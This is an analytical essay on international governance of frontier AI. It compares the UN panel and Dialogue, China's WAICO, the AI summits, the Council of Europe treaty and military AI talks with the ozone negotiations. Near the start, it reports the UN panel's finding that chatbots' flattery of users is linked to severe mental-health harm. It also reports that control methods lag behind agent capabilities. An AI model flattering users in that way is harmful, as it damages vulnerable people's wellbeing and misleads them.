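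The panel presented its first report in July 2026, after three months' work, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). It estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents are developing more slowly. It also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. The panel acknowledged a difficulty in its own method, which is that policymakers need evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The American expert in the ozone working group had made much the same point about waiting for certainty.

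The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work on evidence, as Tanner and colleagues report. The General Assembly had in any case asked for a report that was "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This division of labour is reasonable, and UNEP's scientific committee worked in a similar way. But the ozone scientists had negotiators waiting for their results, whereas the AI panel presents its findings to a Dialogue that has no draft to change.

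### What the UN has asked the Dialogue to do

The Advisory Body's 2024 report proposed both the panel and the Dialogue, along with a fund, a network for training and an exchange for technical standards. The Advisory Body also considered an international agency that could monitor and enforce rules, but did not recommend creating one yet. Governments promised a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. The General Assembly set up both without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325.

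The resolution lists seven subjects for the Dialogue:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI;
- its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

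A discussion of limits on frontier AI could fit under the first or sixth of these, but the resolution contains no request for one. Besides the co-chairs' summaries, it provides for one text that governments themselves have to agree on. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, are to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas" for international governance, which will feed into a review of the Compact.

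The exclusion of military AI became stricter as governments worked on the text. A UN General Assembly draft of June 2025 only recalled that the Compact's commitments concerned the non-military domain, while the final resolution applies the exclusion directly to the panel and the Dialogue. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the General Assembly's resolution on military uses, excludes civilian ones. Together, the two resolutions mean that no UN process can consider all the uses of a single frontier model. Guterres used his opening speech in Geneva to call again for controls on autonomous weapons, but the Dialogue had no authority to take up the subject.

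UNEP's 1981 order, by contrast, required a draft convention, and delegates met seven times to write it. By the summer of 2027, the Dialogue will have met for about four days. The two differ less in funding, since both have depended partly on voluntary contributions.

UNEP in 1977 might be a fairer comparison. It had only a scientific committee and a research plan then, and the order to draft a treaty came four years later. The UN could follow the same path on AI. The review of the Compact should happen between October 2027 and August 2028, and Oweke thinks governments could use it to add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or to start talks on a legal instrument. They could also decide that the panel and the Dialogue have failed and close them.

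Timing is a serious problem for this plan. UNEP took six years to get from its drafting order to a protocol with limits. If the UN gave an equivalent order in 2028 and worked at the same speed, the limits would arrive in 2034. At the pace the panel describes, the length of task that AI can handle would double ten to eighteen times in those years. The trend may not last that long, but a treaty on this schedule would need a quick way to change its limits, as the Montreal Protocol has.

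Camelli and de Mooij have a more ambitious plan for the Dialogue. They want a single instrument with six annexes, somewhat like a framework convention with protocols. The first annex would set up common tests for frontier models, shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers must disclose information. Others would cover access to computing power, government use of AI and the compatibility of national rules. The plan would give a later treaty something to build on, especially for verification. But as outlined, none of the annexes would cap what a country may train or deploy, so the instrument would not bind states to restraint even if every state ratified it.

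### What governments wanted in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a commentary by three legal scholars. They contrast the Dialogue with the more exclusive forums where most international work on AI has taken place so far, such as the G7 and the OECD, and think it could connect these forums without replacing them. By attendance, at least, the Dialogue was a success, with more than three times as many states as UNEP's working group on the ozone convention.

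The organisers had spent six months collecting views beforehand and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first among the subjects. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

The ranking is unsurprising because most UN members are developing countries. The Group of 77 told the Dialogue that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for computing infrastructure, finance, technology transfer and stronger universities and regulators. It recognised the need for safety and human oversight, but also asked for full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own rules. A government that values this freedom highly may be reluctant to accept an international limit, whoever hosts the talks.

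The legal scholars found little else that the governments had in common. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 did not mention human rights in their statements. Uruguay delivered the Group's statement and evidently left its own position out of it. Few speakers suggested where governments should deal with threats to peace and security from AI development. The recurring theme was access to the technology, which the scholars thought was the topic most likely to produce commitments.

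So a forum that follows its members' wishes will probably spend most of its time on spreading AI more widely. Supporters might see a possible bargain in which developing countries accept safety rules in return for access. The ozone talks ended in a similar bargain, but industrialised countries had by then agreed to cut their own use of CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol's fund brought in developing countries whose use was likely to grow. For AI, the countries whose restraint matters most now are the ones being asked to provide access. Developing countries have little they could withhold to make the United States or China accept a limit.

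### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments are also pursuing AI capacity-building outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang of China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. WAICO is not part of the UN system, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

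SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) summarises the agreement establishing WAICO for European standards bodies. Any state may join. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may also admit observers and create working groups. The organisation's priorities are to build members' capacity through training and joint research, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in AI governance. None of these priorities gives the Council power to limit what members develop, inspect their laboratories or penalise them.

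The World AI Cooperation Organization's membership has grown quickly. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, Fudan University (2026) reported. By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua report by 曹 and 孙 (2026) on a Foreign Ministry briefing. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, Sputnik reported in *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026). Neither the United States nor any EU country is a member.

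Observers disagree about whether WAICO will support the UN or compete with it. China presents it as supporting the UN, and Guterres attended the signing. At the conference that followed, he praised China's open-source models and called for countries to recognise one another's standards for testing models, according to Caixin Global (2026).

CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) collects more sceptical opinions. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, regards the organisation as one of several parallel institutions through which China promotes state control of information. He thinks it could matter without replacing the UN, because members could get used to China's approach there and then argue for it in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks that for now it mostly combines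 aid and training that China already provided country by country. She adds that it could give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

SESEC's list shows that ten of the 29 original signatories were African, and three more African countries had joined by August. Some participants in a Brookings discussion were therefore wrong to say that few African countries had taken part in the launch, which was one reason they dismissed it as an exercise in optics. The complaint about a lack of clear commitments is fairer, though Xi Jinping did promise 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

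On present evidence WAICO competes with the UN mainly in capacity-building, and is not a rival host for talks on binding limits, which it has no mandate to hold. Capacity-building is what governments said they wanted most from the UN. If they can get training and cheap models through Shanghai, they will have less reason to put effort into the Dialogue, and the UN will have less to offer them in any wider bargain. UNEP had no such competitor when it hosted the ozone talks.

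### American objections

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed without a vote. In September 2025, however, President Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI.

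In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members of the scientific panel, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Geneva Dialogue in July, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and ways of deploying AI that preserve liberty.

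The charge of centralised control is the easiest to answer, because the Dialogue cannot order anyone to do anything, the panel may not prescribe policy, and the Group of 77 itself insists on national sovereignty. But this lack of power to compel anyone should worry those who hope that the UN will restrain frontier AI. Giving the Dialogue a mandate like UNEP's would make the American objection much stronger.

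The worry about authoritarian influence is better founded. The panel has some protection from its rules on nationality and conflicts of interest. The Dialogue is less protected because every government can take part in the consultations on a common text, and Blablová's point about a group of supporters for China suggests how a majority might form. Supporters of the UN can reply that American absence would make such a majority more likely. Participants in the Brookings discussion agreed that any forum is more likely to succeed when the United States takes part.

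American domestic policy is consistent with the speeches. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers of the most advanced models to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues explain. The administration is unlikely to accept an international limit on American companies when it will not require them to hold a licence at home.

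American opposition is perhaps the largest difference from the ozone talks, and a better mandate would not remove it. The United States, a leading producer of CFCs, wanted the negotiation that UNEP hosted. The General Assembly can appoint a panel over American objections, and it could open treaty talks by the same kind of vote, but it cannot make the United States ratify the result. A treaty without the United States, which has three-quarters of the capacity of the largest supercomputers, would fail the coverage test. The Brookings participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models.

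## The case for many forums that divide the work

Many people who favour several forums accept that a single effective one would be better, but they doubt that governments can create it while the most powerful ones want different things. They can point to American opposition to the UN's plans as a good example.

### The argument from climate policy

The political scientists Keohane and Victor made the best-known version of this argument in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), a draft of an article they published the following year. They were writing about governments' failure, over two decades, to build one system around the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and its Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Kyoto put no limits on developing countries and the United States never ratified it, so it did little to reduce emissions.

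Meanwhile, governments were making some progress elsewhere. In 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, although energy was only one of 17 subjects on its agenda. The World Bank was setting up a fund to protect forests while the UN talks on deforestation were stuck. Some studies found that the Montreal Protocol had done more than Kyoto to limit warming, because many of the chemicals that destroy ozone also trap heat.

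Keohane and Victor thought a regime complex had two advantages. They called the first *flexibility across issues*. Governments can make different agreements with different partners, so a country that rejects one set of rules may still accept another. They called the second *adaptability over time*. Countries change their minds at different speeds, and when nobody knows which policy will work, governments can try several and keep the better ones.

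A single forum is hard to repair because it has no competitors. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them as their own. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of these credits did not represent real cuts, but the UN process could not fix the scheme and faced strong pressure to issue even more credits. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the group of countries with emission limits so that it could trade in carbon markets, but procedural obstacles kept it out. For years the climate convention had no voting rules, because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused.

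Keohane and Victor's argument is more modest than critics sometimes assume. They conceded that a comprehensive system would probably be better if it were legitimate, adaptable and effective, but objected to comparing a real regime complex with an imaginary treaty that governments would never accept. Keohane (2010), in a lecture also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, advised his audience to "make the best of a bad situation".

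They also listed ways in which a regime complex can go wrong. Its parts may obstruct one another, and countries may shop for whichever forum asks least of them. They therefore proposed six criteria for judging one:

- coherence, or whether its parts support one another;
- accountability to governments and the public;
- effectiveness, which requires suitable rules as well as compliance;
- determinacy, or whether the rules are clear;
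- sustainability, or whether it could survive a political shock;
- epistemic quality, which includes whether its rules fit the science and can change with it.

The climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 did badly on all six.

The ozone case is consistent with this argument. Keohane and Victor expect a single comprehensive regime when nearly all the most powerful states want similar things, and they think ozone became such a case. Regulation encouraged companies to develop substitutes that were often cheaper than the chemicals they replaced, which made deep cuts acceptable. If they are right, the agreement in UNEP's forum owed a good deal to cheap technology. So far, frontier AI models have no cheap substitute that would make governments lose interest in building them.

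The argument applies less clearly to frontier AI than to emissions. If a group of countries makes a tenth of the emission cuts the world needs, it gets roughly a tenth of the benefit, so partial agreements are worth having. A limit on frontier AI may be worth much less if one capable country stays out and its developers build the system everyone else agreed not to build.

Keohane and Victor noticed a climate problem of this second kind. A few governments, or even one, could try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it. The challenge is to stop states from acting, which they called the "analytic opposite" of getting them to cut emissions. A variety of small clubs is good at encouraging action and experiment, but may not be good at preventing something that a single outsider can do alone.

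### Dividing the work on AI

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General supported the proposal. Less than a year later the search for a single institution had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which applies the idea of a regime complex to AI.

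The paper divides the work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and collective security. It argues that all four need to advance at the same time and that they require different members. Every country has an interest in access to AI, so the UN is a natural place to discuss it. Other subjects may need a small group that has the relevant technology or can move quickly, and some forums should give companies and civil society formal membership. Governments can also start with non-binding principles, since treaties on many AI issues will be impossible for some time.

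Dividing the work among forums would stop a dispute over one subject from holding up the rest. Officials in Nairobi could get help with training without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree on frontier models. But separate forums also make it harder to trade concessions. If one forum handles access and another handles safety, nobody is in a position to offer access in return for safety commitments, the bargain some supporters of a UN forum hope for.

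The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges two other drawbacks. With nobody in charge, forums may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and governments are harder to hold to account. Dissatisfied countries can also move to a rival forum or create one. Carnegie cites cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers left the rules there extremely fragmented. It recommends agreeing on shared principles early and including rivals where possible, and it thought Britain was prudent to invite China to the first AI summit.

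The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* takes a more positive view of fragmentation, describing it as "not a failure", but it is about the rules that countries and American states write for the adoption of AI by organisations such as banks, hospitals and city governments. It expressly sets aside chips and data centres. Two banks in different countries can follow different rules on credit decisions without putting each other at risk, so it is reasonable to be relaxed about that variety. The article gives no reason to be equally relaxed about differing limits on frontier AI.

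### What the AI summits agreed

The AI summits are a fairer test, because Britain started them specifically to deal with frontier AI. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, written shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) considered them the only forum dedicated to the most capable systems. The paper's 30 authors included researchers from Chinese institutions and Google DeepMind, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

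| Summit | Convenor | Who was invited | Main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | About 30 governments, leading AI companies, researchers | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | A small group of leaders, a wider group of ministers, companies | Seoul Declaration and a ministerial statement | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
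| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 100 countries, companies, civil society | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined | Endorsed |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | About 100 countries, companies, civil society | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

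The summits' names roughly reflect how their subject changed. At Bletchley Park, governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious harm, including through systems that do not act as people intend. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) points out that they did not try to agree on rules that could pause its development. The Seoul summit kept safety on the agenda but added innovation and inclusion. China joined the ministers' session there but did not endorse their statement.

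France widened the agenda much further, with separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work and culture. Csernatoni had predicted four months earlier that the focus in Paris would shift from safety to economic growth, and it largely did. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the statement. The British government said it wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security.

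The New Delhi summit focused mainly on development and access to AI, and its declaration took note of a voluntary charter on spreading the technology more widely. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, which made it a diplomatic success for India, and it brought the United States back. The two leading AI powers had now endorsed a common text at two of the four summits, but neither text obliged them to limit anything.

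### Results that needed no treaty

The summits produced some useful results quickly. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

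That last promise comes closer to restraint than anything governments have signed at the summits. It is weak because each company chooses its own threshold and can change it later. It also fails the legal test and places no duty on any state.

Velasco and colleagues think the commitments still had some influence on law, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI built on them. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Keohane and Victor would recognise this as adaptability, since one forum tried out an idea and another turned it into a rule. The rule binds companies that offer models in the EU, but not the American or Chinese government.

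The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific assessment, now called the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. An interim version was ready for Seoul, the first full report came out just before the Paris summit, and a second followed in February 2026. The summits therefore gave governments a common account of the evidence more than two years before the UN's scientific panel first presented anything, in July 2026.

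Bengio helps to lead both of the international reports on the risks of AI. The duplication may have done some good, though it looks wasteful. Tanner and colleagues record that participants in a Brookings discussion saw different forums converging on the same risks, such as help with biological weapons and disruption to jobs, partly because the two reports had identified them. Both reports also found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. The science is probably the most coherent part of the regime complex for AI.

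Britain and the United States set up national AI safety institutes around the time of the first summit, and both still exist. In May 2026 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies currently take part voluntarily. If a treaty ever requires tests of frontier models, governments will already have people who know how to run them.

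### Proposals to repair the summit series

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, formal mandate or fixed scope. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, then has a year or less to organise the event and negotiate a text. Delegates to UNEP's ozone talks returned to the draft from their previous session, but delegates in New Delhi had no such draft. India was also free to choose subjects quite different from those at Bletchley Park.

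This informality was an advantage at first, as Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. Britain could call a summit without asking a UN committee for permission. The next date on the calendar also served as a deadline, and for this reason the companies in Seoul promised their frameworks for Paris. But the early hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI, and there was no guarantee that later ones would. The memo recommended several changes to make the series less dependent on the host:

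- Countries would bid to host, with some rotation between regions, and the core members would choose the winner two years ahead.
- The previous, current and next hosts would work together on a plan covering several years.
- A small permanent team would stay on from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by the host.
- Officials and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.

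The authors considered scope most important. They noted that the Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because its scope was clearly defined, and warned that a broad agenda could draw the summits into unrelated disputes, such as those over social media. They proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. A core group of countries with advanced AI industries or relevant expertise would discuss the governance of the most capable systems, with the leading companies as members or observers. A larger group would discuss uses of AI in the public interest, on an agenda set by the host.

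The ozone comparison is good, although the dispute over halons showed that UNEP's scope was less settled than it now appears. Delegates could argue over this because they had a written mandate and a draft protocol, which the AI summits lack. A narrower agenda would help only if governments also decided what they were trying to produce.

The memo suggests that participating countries agree on an explicit mandate. If the core group decided to draft limits on frontier AI, the summits would begin to resemble the ozone talks. The memo does not propose this, and it would leave hosts the final say over what their own summits deliver. Paris and New Delhi both chose broad agendas, so the summits have moved away from the memo's main recommendation. Csernatoni also wanted each forum to find a niche, and thought the summits' niche should be pushing for binding treaties on fast-moving, high-risk technologies,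 but no summit has yet opened negotiations on such a treaty.

### The G7's reporting framework

The G7's Hiroshima Process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the group, and produced principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies can report how they follow the code by answering a standard set of questions, and the OECD publishes the answers. This reporting is more continuous than a summit because OECD staff run it regardless of which country chairs the G7.

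In May 2026 the G7 updated the Hiroshima Process reporting framework alongside a meeting of its digital ministers. A month later the leaders met at Évian, in France, and adopted nine declarations, none of which, Tanner and colleagues note, mentioned the Hiroshima Process. The discussions on AI focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, and executives from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for lunch. Without the leaders' attention, the framework can continue but is unlikely to become compulsory.

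### The Council of Europe's treaty

The best evidence for dividing the work comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024, before the UN had set up its Dialogue. The convention requires parties to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Csernatoni called the treaty one of the first times the United States and the EU had formally aligned on AI regulation.

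Keohane and Victor's argument explains this success quite well. The Council of Europe had drafted human rights treaties for decades, and most of its members already accepted similar standards. It could invite other interested countries without having to persuade all 193 UN members. Eleven non-member states took part in the drafting, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Argentina (Council of Europe, 2025).

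Albania became the 21st signatory of the AI convention on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 15 of the Council's members, the EU, and five of the eleven non-member states that helped draft the convention: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The EU signed for its 27 members, so the only Council members not covered by a signature are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye. China is not on the list either.

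Ratification has been much slower. By 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May of that year. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States are not members either, so if all four ratified, the total would reach five but the convention would still not enter into force.

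The convention cannot enter into force in 2026. Even if four more signatories, including three members, had ratified it on 24 October, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027. It will therefore end the year signed, but with its main duties not yet binding on anyone. The Vienna Convention was also slow to enter into force, but it needed four times as many ratifications.

When the convention takes effect, each party's duties will depend partly on its own choices. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has promised to apply them, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply them through its AI Act, so for companies in Europe the treaty mostly confirms existing law. Nick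 Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the EU signed to spread the AI Act's approach abroad, and that the opt-in design makes the treaty less binding than its signatories suggest (Computer Weekly, *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*).

Csernatoni adds that the treaty sets minimum standards with few specific duties and has no strong system for reporting or enforcement. Much the same was true of the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose value lay in what followed. The AI treaty leaves room for something similar. Its preamble, as reproduced by the legal site Lagen.nu, recognises the treaty's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. A later protocol could set limits, but the drafters, unlike the governments in Vienna, did not set a date for one.

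### Exclusions for security, defence and research

Under Article 3, a party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

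The treaty applies when a police force uses facial recognition to find a shoplifter. If an intelligence agency uses the same software to find a foreign spy, its government can treat the matter as national security and not apply the treaty. The treaty does not cover an army that uses the software to select targets. Reiners cited Israel's use of AI to choose and attack targets in Gaza as an example of something the treaty would not affect, although Israel has signed it.

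Supporters can reply that the exclusions made the treaty possible. Governments closely guard their freedom of action on security, and a draft that covered their armies and intelligence services might have attracted very few signatures. The drafters had little choice about excluding defence, because the Council's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its work. In a regime complex, other forums are supposed to cover what one forum leaves out.

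That reply works only if the other forums exist and can do the job. The CCW and REAIM discuss military uses of AI, but no forum has a clear mandate to address how intelligence agencies use it. The exclusion for research is the most serious one for frontier AI, because a limit on how companies train models would have to apply before release. The AI summits are the obvious place to discuss that stage, but they have produced only voluntary promises.

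The Council of Europe's convention shows that a regional body can write a binding treaty on AI and get the United States to sign it. It is much weaker evidence that dividing the work will lead to limits on the most capable systems. A protocol could extend the treaty to research and development if the parties wanted one. Extending it to defence would be hard to reconcile with the Council's statute, so limits on military AI will have to come from a different forum.

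## The case for starting with military and great-power talks

The Council of Europe had to leave defence out of its AI treaty, but defence ministries and arms-control diplomats have forums of their own. Some people would start in those forums, particularly with the United States and China, because a few military powers might agree years before 193 UN members could. Other countries could join later.

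### Why start with the military powers

Limits on a weapon depend on the people who buy, test and command it. A digital ministry can sign a declaration on autonomous drones, but it cannot tell an air force how to program them. Defence officials can, and they know which limits their forces could accept in a war.

Military talks can also be more specific than talks on trustworthy AI, which can go on for days without naming anything a country would have to stop doing. A rule against letting software launch a nuclear missile, for example, is easy to state. Governments have an obvious reason to want such rules, since a machine's error could start a war that neither side intended. Autonomous weapons are also already in use. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) mentions growing alarm at their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle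 East.

A small group should find it easier to agree. Suppose each government has a 99% chance of accepting a given text, whatever the others do. The chance that two governments both accept it is then about 98%. If 128 governments must all accept it, as in the CCW, the chance falls to about 28%. An agreement between the United States and China would also come close to passing the coverage test, because the two countries have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

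This arithmetic overstates the advantage, because governments do not object at random. The United States was one of the main opponents of a binding mandate in the CCW, and it would bring the same objections to a smaller meeting. A smaller meeting mostly removes the risk that a quarrel between countries outside it will stall the talks.

Rivals also have a reason to avoid limits that has nothing to do with numbers. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called it a "prisoner's dilemma" at the REAIM summit in February 2026, Dawn reported. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to give up a weapon. Each scores the possible outcomes like this:

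- 4 points if it alone keeps the weapon;
- 3 points if both give it up;
- 2 points if both keep it;
- 1 point if it alone gives it up.

A country gains a point by keeping the weapon, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep it and score 2, although both would score 3 if they gave it up. Direct talks can help, because each country can agree to give up the weapon only if the other does. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, which is hard when the weapon is software.

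Some military uses of AI do not create this dilemma. A president has good reason to stop a machine from launching nuclear missiles by mistake, even if a rival is willing to take that risk. Governments can agree on this quickly because they give up little by doing so, but for the same reason the agreement may not change much. The case for starting with military talks therefore depends on whether easy agreements lead to ones that require governments to give up more.

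The argument about who controls the systems is stronger for weapons than for frontier AI, because private companies build the leading models. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, acknowledged the companies' importance when it launched voluntary guidelines for businesses that supply military AI, in partnership with the UN human rights office and with Microsoft among its collaborators. A limit on training would need officials with authority over the companies, and many of those officials work outside defence ministries. Even in the talks with China, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, did much of the American work on the channel for AI incidents.

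Supporters can find some encouragement in the ozone talks, where much of the hard bargaining took place in small groups, including Tolba's private sessions with heads of delegation. But those groups worked on a draft that went back to a full meeting. The US-China dialogue has no larger meeting to send its results to, so other countries would have to be willing to join an agreement they had no part in writing.

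### The results so far

The table compares the main results of these talks with the three tests of binding restraint. Its last column covers only the United States and China, although an agreement on autonomous weapons would also need Russia and Israel.

| Result | Legal duty | Limit on own conduct | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | No | General principles | Both endorsed |
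| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | No | General principles | United States only |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | No | Principles, somewhat more concrete | Neither |
| US Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | Standards of care | United States only |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | No | Mainly further discussion | Addressed to all UN members |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | No | Yes | Both |
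| US-China incident channel, 2026 | No | No | Both |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | No | Yes, by an American official's account | Both |
| CCW mandate on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Both are parties |

The nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding come closest to passing every test, since both fail only the legal one. This supports the case for great-power talks, because the United States and China have not accepted a shared limit on their own conduct in the larger forums.

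### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which are military AI talks led by middle powers. Support grew at first, with more than 50 countries endorsing the Call to Action from The Hague in 2023 and more than 60 endorsing the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school. China endorsed the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul. Dawn's report mistakenly says China endorsed neither.

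Only 35 countries signed Pathways to Action at the third summit, in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. RSIS counted 40 endorsers later that month. The Spanish Foreign Ministry now lists 45, including three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) and Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

Delegates told Reuters that the number was low partly because relations between the United States and its European allies were tense, and some governments hesitated to sign joint agreements without knowing how those relations would develop. RSIS mentions the fear at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. The summit had also been delayed from the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum in the meantime.

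The text itself may have put some countries off. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The document's 20 principles cover human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. The document also encourages governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so each can decide what to reveal.

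If Afina is right, stronger REAIM texts get fewer signatures. Real limits might justify losing 15 or 20 endorsers, but Pathways to Action contains only slightly firmer principles than its predecessors, and the summit lost the support of the United States.

Pathways to Action also left out the boldest ideas of REAIM's expert commission, which made five main recommendations in September 2025. RSIS found two of them in the text: to base military AI on ethics and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. It did not find the other three, which were a permanent dialogue, a network of experts, and a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

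Of the five recommendations, only the nuclear one could have led directly to binding restraint. RSIS thinks its omission was unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. The permanent dialogue would also have been useful, because REAIM, like the AI summits, depends on whichever country volunteers to host it. The meeting in A Coruña ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth.

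UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said in A Coruña that REAIM was at an "inflection point". He argued that the summits had created interest in the subject, but that UN processes were growing and governments needed to make the different efforts fit together. RSIS suggests that any further summit should work on putting existing declarations into practice instead of producing new ones. That would be a sensible use of the meetings, but it would make REAIM a place for implementing voluntary standards, with little prospect of negotiating a treaty.

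### The American declaration and the UN resolutions

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 summit in The Hague, and published a revised version that November. The countries that endorse it promise to review the legality of AI weapons, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and to test systems throughout their working lives. They also promise to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Fifty-eight countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

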